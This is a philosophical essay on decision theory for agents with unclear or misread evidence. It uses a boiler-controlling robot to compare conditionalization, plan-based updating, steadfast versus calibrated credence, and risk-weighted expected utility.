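In the cases so far, the agent's evidence has been true. Schoenfield notes that some philosophers allow an agent's evidence to include false propositions, and she leaves open whether they are right. A machine can certainly conditionalize on a false proposition.

Suppose an installer has swapped the pressure gauge's wires in 10% of boilers, so those gauges send "low" when the pressure is high and "high" when it is low. The pressure is equally likely to be low or high, whether or not the wires are swapped. Starting the boiler gains 1 if the pressure is low and loses 20 if it is high, while leaving it off is worth 0. The robot receives "low", conditionalizes on the pressure being low, and becomes certain of it.

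The robot starts the boiler under both the standard rule and the self-confident rule. Once it is certain that the pressure is low, conditioning on its own credences can make it certain that the wires are correct but can't make it doubt the pressure. Given this message, the designer's prior assigns low pressure a probability of 0.9. Starting the boiler then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−20) = −1.1, so her chooser leaves it off.

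In this case the robot's credences reveal which message it received, so the chooser has every input it needs. But the robot has set the probability of high pressure to 0, and conditioning can never raise a probability from 0. Isaacs and Levinstein's rule does not remove false certainties that the agent already has. They write that the confidence their rule adds cannot lead an agent astray, because the possibilities it ignores are always false, and they are right about those possibilities. Conditioning on having received the message does better, because the robot did receive it, even though the message was false. If the robot shares the designer's prior, its credence in low pressure is then 0.9.

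With other false evidence, the self-confident rule gives no answer. Suppose a faulty diagnostic routine for the belief store reports that the ninth decimal place of the robot's credence in rain is 7, when it is actually 8. After conditionalizing on the report, the robot gives its actual decision situation a probability of 0, so the self-confident formula requires dividing by 0. The rule is therefore undefined for every decision, including whether to shut the gas valve, even though the ninth decimal place has nothing to do with gas.

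Isaacs and Levinstein's representation theorem excludes such agents. Using the self-confident rule, the agent that gave the true state a credence of only 0.2 won every bet. It would also win every bet with a credence of 0.001, but at 0 the formula breaks down.

The designer can still give an answer. She knows that diagnostic routines sometimes fail, so her prior gives positive probability to this false report occurring with the store's actual contents. If the fault is unrelated to leaks and she regards the stored credence of 0.3 in a leak as accurate, her probability of a leak is also 0.3, and her chooser shuts the valve. She can face the same difficulty if the chooser meets a combination of inputs that her own prior gave probability 0. She could prepare by choosing a default act, such as shutting the valve.

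### Which inputs are legitimate?

Isaacs and Levinstein's question about height arises again if a rule may use the agent's evidence even when she is unsure what that evidence is. They call an agent *height-confident* if she acts as though she were sure of her actual height, and *actuality-confident* if she acts as though she were sure of every truth.

An actuality-confident agent has a separate column for each state, so no list of inputs can do better. With the original imperfect detector, the robot's best policy had an expected utility of −0.98. An actuality-confident robot would shut the valve exactly when there was a leak, which has an expected utility of −0.6. No detector could do better than this, but an engineer can't work out from the figure how to build one.

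Isaacs and Levinstein have no objection in principle to either kind of agent, and set both apart from self-confident agents only because both need more than the standard formalism. That reason would also exclude evidence as an input to the choice rule, since in the standard formalism evidence affects choice only through the credences. But this seems to me to reflect only how people have written decision theory. Geanakoplos's plans already assign acts to evidence, which is no stranger than assigning them to credences.

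In Schoenfield's framework, by contrast, the plan to believe every truth and no falsehood is not an update procedure. An update procedure has to give the same credences in any two states in which the agent learns the same thing, and some truths differ between such states. She relates this to the philosopher Ned Hall's distinction between two kinds of expert. We defer to a *database expert* because she has a lot of information, and to an *analyst expert* because she processes information well. Schoenfield's ideal agent is a perfect analyst, which may use its evidence in any way but may use a fact such as its own height only if its evidence includes that fact.

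Neither line quite fits a machine. An engineer would ask whether a physical connection can make the act depend on the quantity at the time of choice. Evidence that leaves a trace in memory passes this test, and so does height if a configuration file records it. A leak does not, because the robot has access to it only through its detector. If the connection is unreliable, the input is whatever arrives at the chooser, not the quantity it is supposed to measure. A chooser connected to a bad height sensor is therefore confident only of the sensor's output, not of height, and the designer's prior determines how much can be inferred about height from that output. Allowing evidence as an input doesn't lead to actuality-confidence, since most facts have no such connection to the chooser.

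This test is consistent with the constraint that Schwarz considers, on which an agent's options should contain no information that the agent is unsure of, because that constraint applies to options and not to inputs. The robot only has to accept or decline the bet, and neither option contains information about the source of the forecast. "Accept the bet if the airport sent the forecast" does contain such information, but it is a policy that the designer chooses in advance.

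### Why not give the input to the belief module?

An engineer could object that these extra inputs are unnecessary, because the module that forms the robot's beliefs could receive any input the chooser can. If that module conditioned its beliefs on those inputs, the standard rule would lead to equally good choices.

This is correct for the log of forecasts. If the belief module used the log, it would store 0.8 after an airport forecast and 0.4 after a newspaper forecast. The standard rule would then accept only after an airport forecast, giving an expected utility of 0.3. The same holds for any input whose value the module can condition on using the designer's prior, because the same acts maximise expected utility whether the belief module or the chooser conditions on that value.

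Giving the log to the belief module also keeps the robot's answers consistent with its bets. If only the chooser reads the log, the robot might tell its owner that the probability of rain is 0.6, the number in its store, and then bet as though it were 0.8 or 0.4. Someone who used its answers to predict its bets would often be wrong. A constructivist would say that the bets show the robot's real credences and that the store merely contains an outdated number, but the owner would be misled either way. An engineer who can give the log to the belief module should normally do so.

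She can't always do so, as Hal's builder found. The belief module may be sealed, or other programs may depend on its present output. Also, if the module already assigns probability 1 to a falsehood, it can't conditionalize on a true report that contradicts that falsehood, because it gives the report a probability of 0. It would have to go back to an earlier prior.

Treating the store's own contents as evidence raises a further difficulty. Suppose the robot with the perfect detector hasn't noticed the detector's silence, and its store holds 0.3 for a leak. If a routine reports this entry to the belief module, the module can infer that there is no leak and change the entry to 0, which makes the report out of date. A second report would describe the new entry, but recording it would change the store again. A cleverly designed module might reach credences that correctly describe themselves, at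 least for a few entries. The chooser doesn't need such credences, because it reads the store after the last update and writes nothing back.

So the objection holds when an engineer can freely redesign the belief module and the input is not the module's own contents. In other cases, giving the chooser a separate input can improve decisions that would be hard to improve through better beliefs.

### Whose prior sets the standard?

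"Best policy" means best by some probability function, and the designer's may differ from the agent's. Suppose that the robot thinks the airport and the newspaper are equally reliable, with rain after 60% of forecasts from each. The designer gives them 80% and 40%. They evaluate the two policies as follows:

| | designer's prior | robot's prior |
|---|---|---|
| always accept | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| accept only after an airport forecast | 0.3 | 0.1 |

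The policy that uses the log gains 0.1 under the designer's prior but loses 0.1 under the robot's, because under the robot's prior it turns down a good bet half the time. Good's theorem guarantees only that the best use of the log under a given prior does no harm under that same prior, and the best use under the robot's prior is to ignore the log. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer one prior over the other.

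Schoenfield evaluates an update procedure by the agent's credences before it learns anything, while Isaacs and Levinstein use its present credences. If the agent always conditionalizes one prior on true evidence, the redundancy argument applies, and the same act is best by either standard given the agent's actual input. If its credences vary for no good reason, as in the example of Jane's high and low credences, there may be no single agent whose prior we can use.

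The designer avoids that problem because she evaluates every possible input by one prior, fixed before the robot is switched on. She also chooses the program, so she can only choose it by her own probabilities. But if the robot has seen data that she hasn't, its credences are evidence for her, and her prior should determine how much she trusts them. When her probabilities given its credences equal those credences (condition M), her best policy among those that depend only on its credences is to let it maximise expected utility by them. If she thinks the robot's trust in the newspaper is just an error, she should correct for it.

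The designer's prior justifies the program to her, but it doesn't show that the robot would be irrational to prefer a different program. A person has no designer, so the standard has to come from her own earlier or present credences, or from some view about which prior her evidence supports. An argument that she should adopt a rule by her own standards then works only if those credences favour the rule.

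The designer may also be wrong. Simeone shows that when an agent learns from data using an assumed model and prior, its expected utility reliably estimates its performance only if those assumptions are valid. If the designer instead works from recorded frequencies, each new input divides her records into smaller groups. With ten yes-or-no inputs and 1,000 records, she has fewer than one record per column on average. Good's theorem assumes she already has the probabilities for every column, so it doesn't rule out bad choices caused by poor estimates.

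Simeone gives a bound on how far an observed frequency is likely to be from the true one. For a yes-or-no question and 100 records, the two frequencies differ by at most about 0.15 with at least 95% probability. If it rained after 40 of 100 newspaper forecasts, the true frequency could therefore still be above one half, in which case the robot should accept the bet after a newspaper forecast too. By this bound, the designer would need about 220 newspaper forecasts, with rain after 40% of them, to be 95% confident that declining was better.

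## What if the agent may misread its evidence or misapply its rule?

An agent that makes mistakes should adopt the rule with the best expected results, taking those mistakes into account. This may differ from the rule that would be best if the agent always followed it correctly. Schoenfield's argument for conditioning on receipt assumes that the agent carries out each rule correctly, so it doesn't establish which rule an unreliable agent should adopt.

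### Following a rule and adopting one

Suppose a gas alarm has shut down the boiler, and the robot must decide whether to relight the burner. Relighting it gains 1 if conditions are safe and loses 100 if they are not, while leaving it off is worth 0. The prior probability that conditions are safe is 0.95. A basement display always shows correctly whether conditions are safe, and the robot watches it through a camera.

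Relighting the burner exactly when the display shows "safe" has an expected utility of 0.95, and no other rule does better. But the robot's vision software sometimes takes "safe" for "unsafe" or the reverse. A robot that adopts this rule in fact relights the burner when it *registers* "safe":

| misreading rate | safe, and registers "safe" | unsafe, and registers "safe" | value of relighting, given "safe" registered | value of the rule |
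|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.95 | 0 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 2% | 0.931 | 0.001 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| 20% | 0.76 | 0.01 | −0.31 | −0.24 |

At a misreading rate of 20%, conditions are safe in 98.7% of the cases where the robot registers "safe". But relighting the burner is worthwhile only if this probability is above 100/101, or about 99%. The probability drops to that threshold at a misreading rate of about 16%, and above that rate the robot should leave the burner off whatever it registers.

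Misreading an "unsafe" display does more harm than misreading a "safe" one. The rule is still worth 0.66 if the software misreads 20% of "safe" displays and 2% of "unsafe" ones, but −0.07 if those rates are reversed. A designer who doesn't know the misreading rate can use her average estimate for this decision, because the rule's value falls linearly as the rate rises. If she thinks the rate is equally likely to be 2% or 40%, the average is 21%, and the robot should leave the burner off.

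Schoenfield (2018), in *An Accuracy Based Approach to Higher Order Evidence*, distinguishes how good it is to conform to a plan from how good it is to make that plan. A holiday on the moon would be more exciting than a camping trip, but someone who plans one will probably end up moping at home. Schoenfield had already drawn this distinction in a 2015 paper, and Horowitz (2025), in *Plans, Learning, and Deferring*, illustrates it with a person who is always late. It may be best for him to leave the house at 10:15, but he should plan to leave at 10, because he would be late if he planned to leave at 10:15.

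### Updating with a known tendency to misread

In *Updating Without Evidence*, Isaacs and Russell (2022) apply this distinction to rules for updating. They begin with the plan to believe every truth and no falsehood. Someone who makes this plan has to guess what is true and may end up certain of many falsehoods.

In their basic model, an agent guesses which state it is in and then adopts the credences that its rule prescribes for that state. In the earlier pressure dial example, the robot could rule out every position except the true one and its two neighbours. Now suppose its software registers a single position, which is equally likely to be any of those three. Conditioning on receipt prescribes certainty of the true position, so a robot that adopts this rule becomes certain of whatever position it registers and is wrong two thirds of the time.

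A robot that adopts ordinary conditionalization instead divides its credence equally among the registered position and its two neighbours. These are exactly the positions that could have led it to register what it did. Isaacs and Russell show that this is the most accurate plan to adopt by any strictly proper measure. For a bet of 1 on whether the position is odd or even, the expected gains are:

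| | carried out perfectly | adopted by the robot that misreads |
|---|---|---|
| conditionalize | −1 | +1/3 |
| condition on receipt | +1 | −1/3 |

If the needle is at 40 and a conditionalizing robot registers 39, it leaves open 38, 39 and 40. Two of these are even, so it bets on even and wins. It also wins if it registers 41, and loses only if it correctly registers 40. Which rule does better depends on the error rate. If the robot registers the true position 90% of the time, conditioning on receipt gains an average of 0.8, while conditionalizing on the same three positions loses an average of 0.8.

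One rule covers both cases. Suppose the agent guesses that the state is *t*. Isaacs and Russell prove that the most accurate plan sets its credence in each state *s* to

P(the state is *s* | the agent guesses *t*)

This is the column-by-column method with the guess as the input, so it also gives the best act for each guess, as long as the agent reliably maximises expected utility using the resulting credences.

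Considering only rules that the agent can be certain of following would rule out any updating on the dial, though it might seem safer. The robot may do at 39 or 41 whatever a rule prescribes at 40, so a rule that it is certain to follow must prescribe the same credences at all three. The same reasoning applies at 41 and 42, and so on around the dial.

In another of their examples, a woman is waiting in a café for an old friend. The next person to come in is equally likely to be her friend or a similar-looking stranger. She always recognises her friend, but she mistakes a stranger for her friend half the time. Her evidence has the same structure as in the case of the robot's unnoticed silence, because seeing her friend rules out a stranger, but seeing a stranger rules out nothing. Conditionalizing therefore requires her to be certain that it is her friend if it is, and to have a credence of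 1/2 that it is her friend if it is a stranger.

If she plans to do this, she also becomes certain that she is seeing her friend in half of the cases where a stranger comes in. Her expected squared error is then about 0.31, compared with 0.25 if she ignores what she sees. The best plan is to have a credence of 2/3 that it is her friend when she guesses "friend", and to be certain that it is a stranger when she guesses "stranger". Its expected squared error is about 0.17. She could not move from 1/2 to 2/3 by conditionalizing on any proposition about who came in.

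Conditionalizing on the true member of a partition remains the best plan only under two conditions. First, the agent must never mistake a state for one in a different member of the partition. Second, any given guess must be equally likely in every state within a member, so that the guess carries no further information about the state. For the robot with the dial, no partition that would tell it anything about the position meets both conditions.

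The recommended plan doesn't require the agent to be certain of its guess, or even to have beliefs about it. Isaacs and Russell say that the guess need not correspond to any psychological process, since it may only be a way to calculate how the agent's credences vary with the world. They compare choosing a plan to assembling the best believing robot from a fixed stock of parts. This procedure doesn't take evidence as an input. In the dial case, the set of three positions plays the role of evidence only because of the kind of mistakes the robot makes.

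The model assumes that the agent makes the same kind of mistakes under every plan. This is false in the last example. A woman's brother is a finalist in a music competition. He has a 90% chance of getting into music school if he wins and a 10% chance if he loses. If she aims for a credence of 0.8 or more that he will get in, she becomes certain he will. If she aims for 0.2 or less, she becomes certain he won't. Otherwise she stays at 0.5.

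Suppose he wins. If she aims high, her expected squared error is 0.1, compared with 0.25 if she stays at 0.5. But the logarithmic measure of accuracy penalises certainty in a falsehood without limit, so it favours staying at 0.5. If she has a decision to make, the better plan depends on the stakes. If she will be offered a bet of 1 at even stakes that he gets in, certainty leads her to accept it, for an expected gain of 0.8. If the bet instead gains 1 or loses 20, certainty still leads her to accept it, but with an expected loss of 1.1, so she should plan to stay at 0.5.

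### Misfires and biased inquiry

In *Updating for Externalists*, Gallow (2018) reaches a similar view but keeps evidence as an input. He argues that externalists about evidence should give up conditionalization.

Gallow considers someone guessing which of three cups hides a ball. She guesses cup 2, and a friend then shows her that one of the other two cups is empty. As in the Monty Hall problem, conditionalizing on that cup's being empty raises her credence in cup 2 from 1/3 to 1/2, whichever cup she sees. She knows this in advance, so Gallow asks why she should wait to look before raising her credence. But if she adopts 1/2 now, conditionalizing will raise it to 2/3. Unless she is certain, conditionalizing will change whatever credence she adopts.

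She can also use the cups to deceive herself, as in an example that Gallow takes from Salow. She finds someone who knows whether she is popular and asks them to put the ball under cup 2 if and only if she is. After each round, she conditionalizes and plays again. Her credence that she is popular rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then to 2/3, 4/5 and 8/9. After ten rounds it is above 0.99, even if she is unpopular.

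Adam Elga's work suggests a defence of conditionalization. The woman knows that her later self will respond rationally to its evidence, but her later self may be unsure of this. She should therefore defer to her later credences only after correcting them for what her evidence turns out to be, which brings her credence in cup 2 back to 1/3. Gallow replies that she doesn't know beforehand which evidence she will have either. Afterwards, if conditionalization is rational, she can work out that 1/2 is the rational credence in cup 2 whichever evidence she has. So he sees no reason why she shouldn't adopt that credence at once.

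The defender of conditionalization then has no good explanation of why the first credence differs from the later one. But some non-partitional evidence doesn't cause the problem. If the woman instead sneaks a look under a random cup and sometimes sees nothing, she may learn any of seven overlapping things, including nothing at all. With the probabilities that Gallow gives, conditionalizing leaves her expected credence in every proposition unchanged.

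Gallow's replacement is the update with the highest expected accuracy among those he thinks are available to an agent who can be unsure of her evidence. Isaacs and Russell describe his agent as having a disposition that matches each possible body of evidence with credences, but may misfire and respond to the wrong body of evidence. In the cups example, Gallow supposes that the disposition misfires only if the ball is under cup 2. The agent is then equally likely to respond as if she had seen either of the other two cups empty, whichever one she was shown.

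She responds as if she saw that cup 1 is empty in half of all cases. The ball is under cup 3 in two thirds of those cases and under cup 2 in the other third. Her credence in cup 2 should therefore remain 1/3 when she responds this way, and playing repeatedly no longer makes her feel more popular. Under Gallow's update, an agent never expects looking to raise or lower her credence on average. When the evidence does reveal what it is, his update agrees with conditionalization.

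Gallow's misfires are a narrower class of error than those in Isaacs and Russell's most general model. His agent always responds correctly to some evidence that she might have had, whereas the woman with the musical brother ends up with credences she hadn't planned to have in any situation. A machine can fail in either way. A camera that confuses two digits sends a valid reading to a working program. A corrupted memory can leave the machine with credences that no reading would have produced.

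### A pilot who may be short of oxygen

An agent can read its evidence correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. Schoenfield discusses Aisha, a pilot who wonders whether she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She knows that her dials and maps support one answer to degree 0.99. After a complex calculation, she concludes that she has enough, which is the answer they support. She then realises that she is flying high enough to risk *hypoxia*, a lack of oxygen that impairs reasoning. Pilots who do this kind of calculation at that altitude get it right only half the time.

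*Steadfasters* think that Aisha should still have a credence of 0.99 that there is enough fuel, since her state of mind has no bearing on what is in the tank. *Calibrationists* think that her credence should fall to 0.5. The disagreement can change what she should do. Suppose flying on gains 1 if she has enough fuel and loses 20 if she doesn't, while turning back is worth 0. Flying on has an expected utility of 0.79 if her credence is 0.99 and −9.5 if it is 0.5.

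Schoenfield first shows that the usual accuracy argument favours steadfastness. On the day before the flight, Aisha should think that, given what the dials will show, the fuel is just as likely to be sufficient whether or not she is hypoxic. So if she conditionalizes, she will be 0.99 confident that the fuel is sufficient. David Christensen suggested that her evidence is really "I am impaired *now*", which might matter to her in a way that "Aisha is impaired on Monday" does not. Schoenfield answers that the most accurate procedure is then to condition on having learned this. She will learn it only if she is impaired on Monday, which again has no bearing on whether the fuel is sufficient.

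The result changes if we compare plans by what happens when Aisha makes them. If she plans to be steadfast, she should expect to give credence 0.99 to a truth half the time and to a falsehood the other half, so her expected squared error is about 0.49. If she plans to calibrate, it is 0.25. Any strictly proper measure gives the same ranking. More generally, if pilots in her position reach the right conclusion with probability *r*, she should plan to give her conclusion credence *r*. With the utilities above, she should fly only if *r* is above about 0.95.

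Each side is right about a different input, either the dials or the pilot's conclusion. At this altitude, there is enough fuel on 99% of the flights where the dials support "enough fuel", but on only half of the flights where the pilot concludes that there is enough. An instrument that computed the answer directly from the dials could safely be steadfast. Aisha's choice depends on the dials only through her own reasoning, so she should treat her conclusion as a reading from an instrument that may be faulty. She will then miss a trip to Hawaii on the flights when she reasons well, but she can't reliably tell those flights from the others.

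Schoenfield objects to planning to be steadfast because a better plan exists. The fact that Aisha may fail to follow the plan is not enough of an objection on its own, since credences distorted by hope or fear are irrational even in someone who can't help having them.

That objection assumes that hypoxia leaves Aisha able to notice her altitude and lower her credence. Horowitz suggests this is plausible because hypoxia and similar impairments cause subtle mistakes more easily than obvious ones, and because an attempt to suspend judgment has only one likely outcome. The objection also assumes that planning to be steadfast would lead Aisha to trust her possibly faulty conclusion. Schoenfield concedes that she might instead realise she doesn't know what the dials support and stay at 0.5, which would make the two plans equally accurate.

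### Judging plans and judging dispositions

In a paper presented to the Aristotelian Society in October 2025, Horowitz argues that neither way of judging plans supports conditionalization. She says we get calibration in Aisha's case if we judge a plan by what happens when someone attempts it, and a series of ever stronger rules if we judge it by what happens when someone carries it out successfully.

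Her argument assumes that a person judges plans in advance, from her own point of view, by how accurate they will make her if she executes them. To choose a credence in H for the case where she learns E, she first asks how likely H is given E. But she will execute the plan only in certain circumstances, which suggests asking how likely H is given more than E:

1. She executes the plan only if she *learns* E, so she should assume that she has learned it. This leads to conditioning on receipt.
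2. Executing the plan means coming to have certain credences, so she should also assume that she has them.
3. If those credences are the rational response to E, she should assume that too.

Horowitz illustrates the second step with an example in which someone learns that her friend will get a pet salamander, either red or spotted. The friend likes her to be right and can somehow match the choice to her beliefs. The friend will choose a red one if she believes it will be red, a spotted one if she believes it will be spotted, and will toss a coin if she remains neutral.

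Conditionalization recommends a credence of 1/2 in each colour, which seems rational. Yet if she plans to be certain that the salamander is red, she will be perfectly accurate. Horowitz concludes from this that something is wrong with judging plans by their execution. A designer who cared only about accuracy would have no reason to object to that certainty. The column method doesn't apply to this case, because the friend's response to the belief violates act-state independence.

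The third step causes more trouble for an unreliable agent. If Aisha judges each response on the assumption that it is rational, she can never take into account evidence that it might be irrational. Horowitz notes that all of these rules seem to recommend a high credence in the hypoxia case.

Horowitz proposes to defend conditionalization as a *disposition*, a tendency to respond to evidence that we can judge from outside. Suppose Connie and Donnie both think that if a pet is a lizard, it is green. When they learn that it is a lizard, Connie becomes confident that it is green, and Donnie becomes confident that it is blue. Only Connie's disposition fits what they both thought before. Super-Connie follows the rule from the third step and will be more accurate than Connie, but she uses information beyond what she has learned. Horowitz holds that we shouldn't expect a rational person to do this.

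This explains why conditionalization seems reasonable as a response to what a person has learned. But evaluating dispositions instead of plans doesn't by itself favour conditionalization. Isaacs and Russell's believing robots also have dispositions, and the best of them often don't conditionalize. Horowitz gets her result by asking whether a disposition is a coherent response to what someone has learned, while Isaacs and Russell ask how accurate it will make that person's beliefs. A designer who is responsible for what a robot does needs Isaacs and Russell's kind of evaluation.

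Horowitz also suggests that the reasoning behind the stronger rules can help us decide when to defer to someone. The philosopher R. A. Briggs proposed that a person should defer to her future credences after correcting them for expected failures to conditionalize. If Horowitz is right, the person should sometimes correct them even if she expects to conditionalize perfectly, because she may already know something about her future situation that her later self won't realise.

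### When doubt about updating makes information unwelcome

Good's theorem requires an agent to be certain that it will conditionalize. Neth emphasises that an agent can lack this certainty even if it always conditionalizes. Whether someone will update correctly is an empirical question, and he argues that rationality shouldn't require certainty about the answer. For instance, a person could have a stroke before the evidence arrives.

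Suppose the boiler robot now reads the display perfectly, but there is a probability *q* that its updating routine will apply the evidence backwards and make it certain of the opposite. Let *L* be the loss from relighting the burner when conditions are unsafe. If the robot doesn't look, it leaves the burner off and gets 0. If it looks, its expected utility is

(1 − *q*) × 0.95 − *q* × 0.05 × *L*

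With *q* at 1%, looking is worth about 0.89 when the loss is 100, but less than 0 when the loss is above 1,881. With *q* at 0.1%, looking is worth less than 0 only when the loss is above about 19,000. For any *q* greater than 0, some loss is large enough that the robot should refuse to look, even though the display is free and always correct. This fits Neth's general claim that if an agent has any positive probability of failing to conditionalize, there is some decision in which maximising expected utility requires it to refuse free information.

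As with the lamp and the hidden switch, looking would do no harm if the robot could be sure of ignoring what it saw. Critics often reject rivals to expected utility theory because those rivals sometimes tell an agent to avoid free information. Neth argues that expected utility theory does the same for an agent with any doubt about how it will update, so this can't be a decisive objection to the rivals.

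In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth argues that such doubt is reasonable for machines, partly because exact conditionalization can require too much computation. Thirty yes-or-no variables have more than a billion combinations. A *Bayesian network* can store their probabilities compactly by recording which variables depend directly on which others, but a machine still has to calculate conditional probabilities from it. Neth cites a 1990 proof by Gregory Cooper that this task is *NP-hard*, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem in a large class that includes the travelling salesperson problem. No known algorithm solves all of these problems quickly.

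Approximation doesn't avoid the difficulty in general. Neth reports that approximating conditionalization is also NP-hard, and that exact conditionalization may not be computable with continuous variables. These results apply to algorithms that must handle every case. The boiler robot's small tables pose no such problem, and the structure of many larger networks makes them easy to compute with. But a general-purpose machine has less reason to assume that its problems will be easy.

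Even so, an agent that only approximates conditionalization need not always avoid free information. Whether it should look depends on how large its errors can be and how much it could lose by them. Suppose the loss is the original 100, and the robot knows that its credence in safe conditions will be within 0.001 of the correct one. It can then choose wrongly only when the two acts are nearly equal in expected value, and the mistake reduces expected value by at most 0.101. Since a perfect reading of the display is worth 0.95, the robot should look.

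Rare but complete failures are more dangerous. The designer can reduce this danger by running two updating routines and relighting the burner only if both calculate a high enough probability that conditions are safe. If each routine fails 1% of the time and the failures are independent, both fail in one case in 10,000, and looking remains worthwhile up to a loss of about 186,000. Two copies of the same program would protect her much less, because they would probably share any fault.

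## Should an agent with unclear evidence follow something other than expected utility?

Unclear evidence is not by itself a reason to give up expected utility. An agent that can estimate how likely its evidence is to be misleading can include that probability in its calculations, as the robot with the unreliable camera did. The main alternatives suit agents that care more about bad outcomes than expected utility allows, or agents that have no single probability to use. Both kinds of alternative can lead an agent to refuse free information. How much that matters depends largely on whether the agent can commit to a policy in advance.

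### Giving more weight to worse outcomes

The standard rule can represent an agent's caution only through its utilities. Someone who prefers $5 for certain to a fair coin toss for $10 must assign $10 less than twice the utility of $5. Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, holds that this leaves out how much weight an agent gives to the worse states, which can differ between two people who share all their credences and utilities. She adds a third attitude, a *risk function* r, which turns probabilities into weights.

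Suppose an act's possible utilities, from worst to best, are u₁, u₂, …, uₙ. Its *risk-weighted expected utility* is

REU = u₁ + r(P(at least u₂)) · (u₂ − u₁) + … + r(P(at least uₙ)) · (uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

Risk-weighted expected utility starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by r of the probability of getting at least that much. As the probability rises from 0 to 1, so does r. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², each uncertain improvement gets less weight than its probability, and the result equals the expected utility of getting the worse result from two independent plays of the gamble. As Easwaran (2026) notes in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, an outcome's weight therefore depends on both its own probability and the probability of a strictly better one.

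In the original valve problem with r(p) = p², the robot shuts the valve once its credence in a leak reaches about 0.11, rather than 0.2.

The usual motive for such rules is a set of preferences that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019), in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, give a version with 100 lottery tickets, of which the agent holds one:

| | ticket 1 | tickets 2–11 | tickets 12–100 |
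|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| B | $0 | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| C | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
| D | $0 | $2,000 | $0 |

Many people prefer A to B because A is safe, but prefer D to C because neither of those is safe. No assignment of utilities to money lets someone with both preferences maximise expected utility, since A and B differ in exactly the way that C and D do. The rule yields both preferences when r(p) = p² and each $1,000 is worth one unit of utility, because A is then worth 1 and B about 0.99, while C is worth 0.012 and D 0.02.

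Caution of this kind doesn't reliably protect an agent from misleading evidence. The robot that reads the pressure dial has credence 2/3 in the wrong answer about whether the position is odd or even, so under the standard rule it accepts bets at even stakes and loses every one. With r(p) = p², such a bet is worth −1 + 2 × (2/3)², or −0.11, and the robot declines. But if a win pays 1.5 instead of 1, the bet is worth 0.11, so the robot accepts and loses every time.

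### A free signal the agent would rather not see

Suppose the robot gains 1 by starting the boiler if the pressure is normal and loses 1 if it isn't. A lamp lights up green 20% of the time. The pressure is normal in 80% of cases when the lamp is lit and in 25% when it is dark. The robot registers whether the lamp is lit, so its evidence is partitional.

With r(p) = p² and credence *p* in normal pressure, starting the boiler is worth −1 + 2*p*², which is positive only if *p* is above about 0.71. Without looking, the robot has a credence of 0.36 and leaves the boiler off. After a green light, starting the boiler is worth 0.28, so the robot starts it. After darkness, the robot leaves the boiler off.

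Before looking, the robot can foresee all this. If it looks, it will lose 1 with probability 0.04, get 0 with probability 0.8 and gain 1 with probability 0.16. By its own rule this is worth

−1 + 0.96² + 0.16² ≈ −0.05

Not looking is worth 0, so the robot refuses the signal and would accept a loss of up to 0.05 to have someone cover the lamp. An expected utility maximiser values the same signal at 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12.

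The difference comes from the weights. Once the light is green, the robot gives the loss a weight of 0.36 and the gain a weight of 0.64. Beforehand, it gives the small chance of a loss a weight of about 0.08, nearly double its probability, and the gain a weight of less than 0.03. Campbell-Moore and Salow report that Buchak defends the refusal on the grounds that evidence that could change an agent's act usually carries some risk of changing it for the worse. For an expected utility maximiser, the possible benefit always makes up for this risk, but for an agent that gives extra weight to bad outcomes, it may not. Campbell-Moore and Salow also cite Peter Wakker's 1988 result that any theory that departs from expected utility in roughly the way the Allais preferences do will sometimes favour refusing free evidence, so a different choice of r would not avoid the problem.

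The −0.05 figure depends on the assumption that the robot can't commit to its later choice in advance. Buchak distinguishes three ways of choosing over time. A *naive* chooser follows whatever plan now looks best and ignores what it will later prefer. A *sophisticated* chooser predicts its later preferences and treats them as fixed. A *resolute* chooser picks a plan and sticks to it. A resolute robot could look at the lamp and still leave the boiler off, so looking would do it no harm.

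The philosopher R. A. Briggs objects that the sophisticated agent ends up with less than it could have had for certain. If someone pays the robot 0.01 to look, looking is still worth about −0.04, so it refuses and gets 0. Yet it could have taken the payment, left the boiler off whatever the lamp showed, and been better off by 0.01 in every state. Buchak replies that this better plan is not among the agent's options. If a person is a series of selves that each decide for themselves, no single self can choose the whole plan. The result is then unfortunate but not irrational, as when two people each act sensibly and end up with an outcome they both dislike. If a person is instead one agent extended over time, she should choose resolutely, and then she takes the payment. Buchak concedes that nobody can accept her theory, sophisticated choice, and the view that such losses are irrational all at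 once.

It is hard to say which picture is right for a person, but for the robot the answer depends on how it is designed. The better plan is available to the robot if its designer installs a policy, but not if the designer installs only the risk-weighted rule, to be applied afresh at each moment.

Even a designer who shares the robot's attitude to risk may not want the second program. Suppose she also uses r(p) = p² but is choosing for 100 independent days. If the robot looks every day and starts the boiler only after green, its total gain averages 12, with a standard deviation of about 4.3. By her rule this is worth roughly 9.6, so she wants the robot to look, but a robot that applies the same rule one day at a time refuses to look on any of the 100 days.

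Resoluteness makes the best policy harder to compute. With risk-weighting, we can no longer find that policy column by column, because an outcome's weight depends on its rank among all the policy's outcomes. In the lottery, whether it is better to plan for $1,000 or the gamble on $2,000 for tickets 1 to 11 depends on what tickets 12 to 100 pay. Briggs makes a similar complaint about simplifying decisions, and Buchak counts it among the drawbacks of her theory.

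### How a risk-sensitive agent should update

Campbell-Moore and Salow (2020) argue in *Accurate Updating for the Risk-Sensitive* that an agent should still conditionalize even if it weighs outcomes differently from expected utility theory.

Using risk-weighted expected utility to evaluate credences first requires a different measure of accuracy from squared error. Under squared error, an agent with the risk function r(p) = p² and a credence of 0.75 would rate a credence of 0.56 above its own, so it would have a reason to change its mind without new evidence. The measure must ensure that an agent using risk weighting rates its own credence best. For r(p) = p², one such measure is squared error divided by the larger of the credence and one minus the credence.

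Suppose the agent will learn whether E is true and now thinks E is as likely as not. Its credence in a hypothesis is 0.7 given E and 0.8 given not-E, so its current credence is 0.75. Before the agent learns anything, the plan to conditionalize scores −0.385 on this measure, with the sign reversed so that higher is better. The plan to stay at 0.75 whatever happens scores −0.375, and Campbell-Moore and Salow prove that every other plan scores lower. But once the agent has learned E and compares credences only across the states in which E is true, 0.7 scores best.

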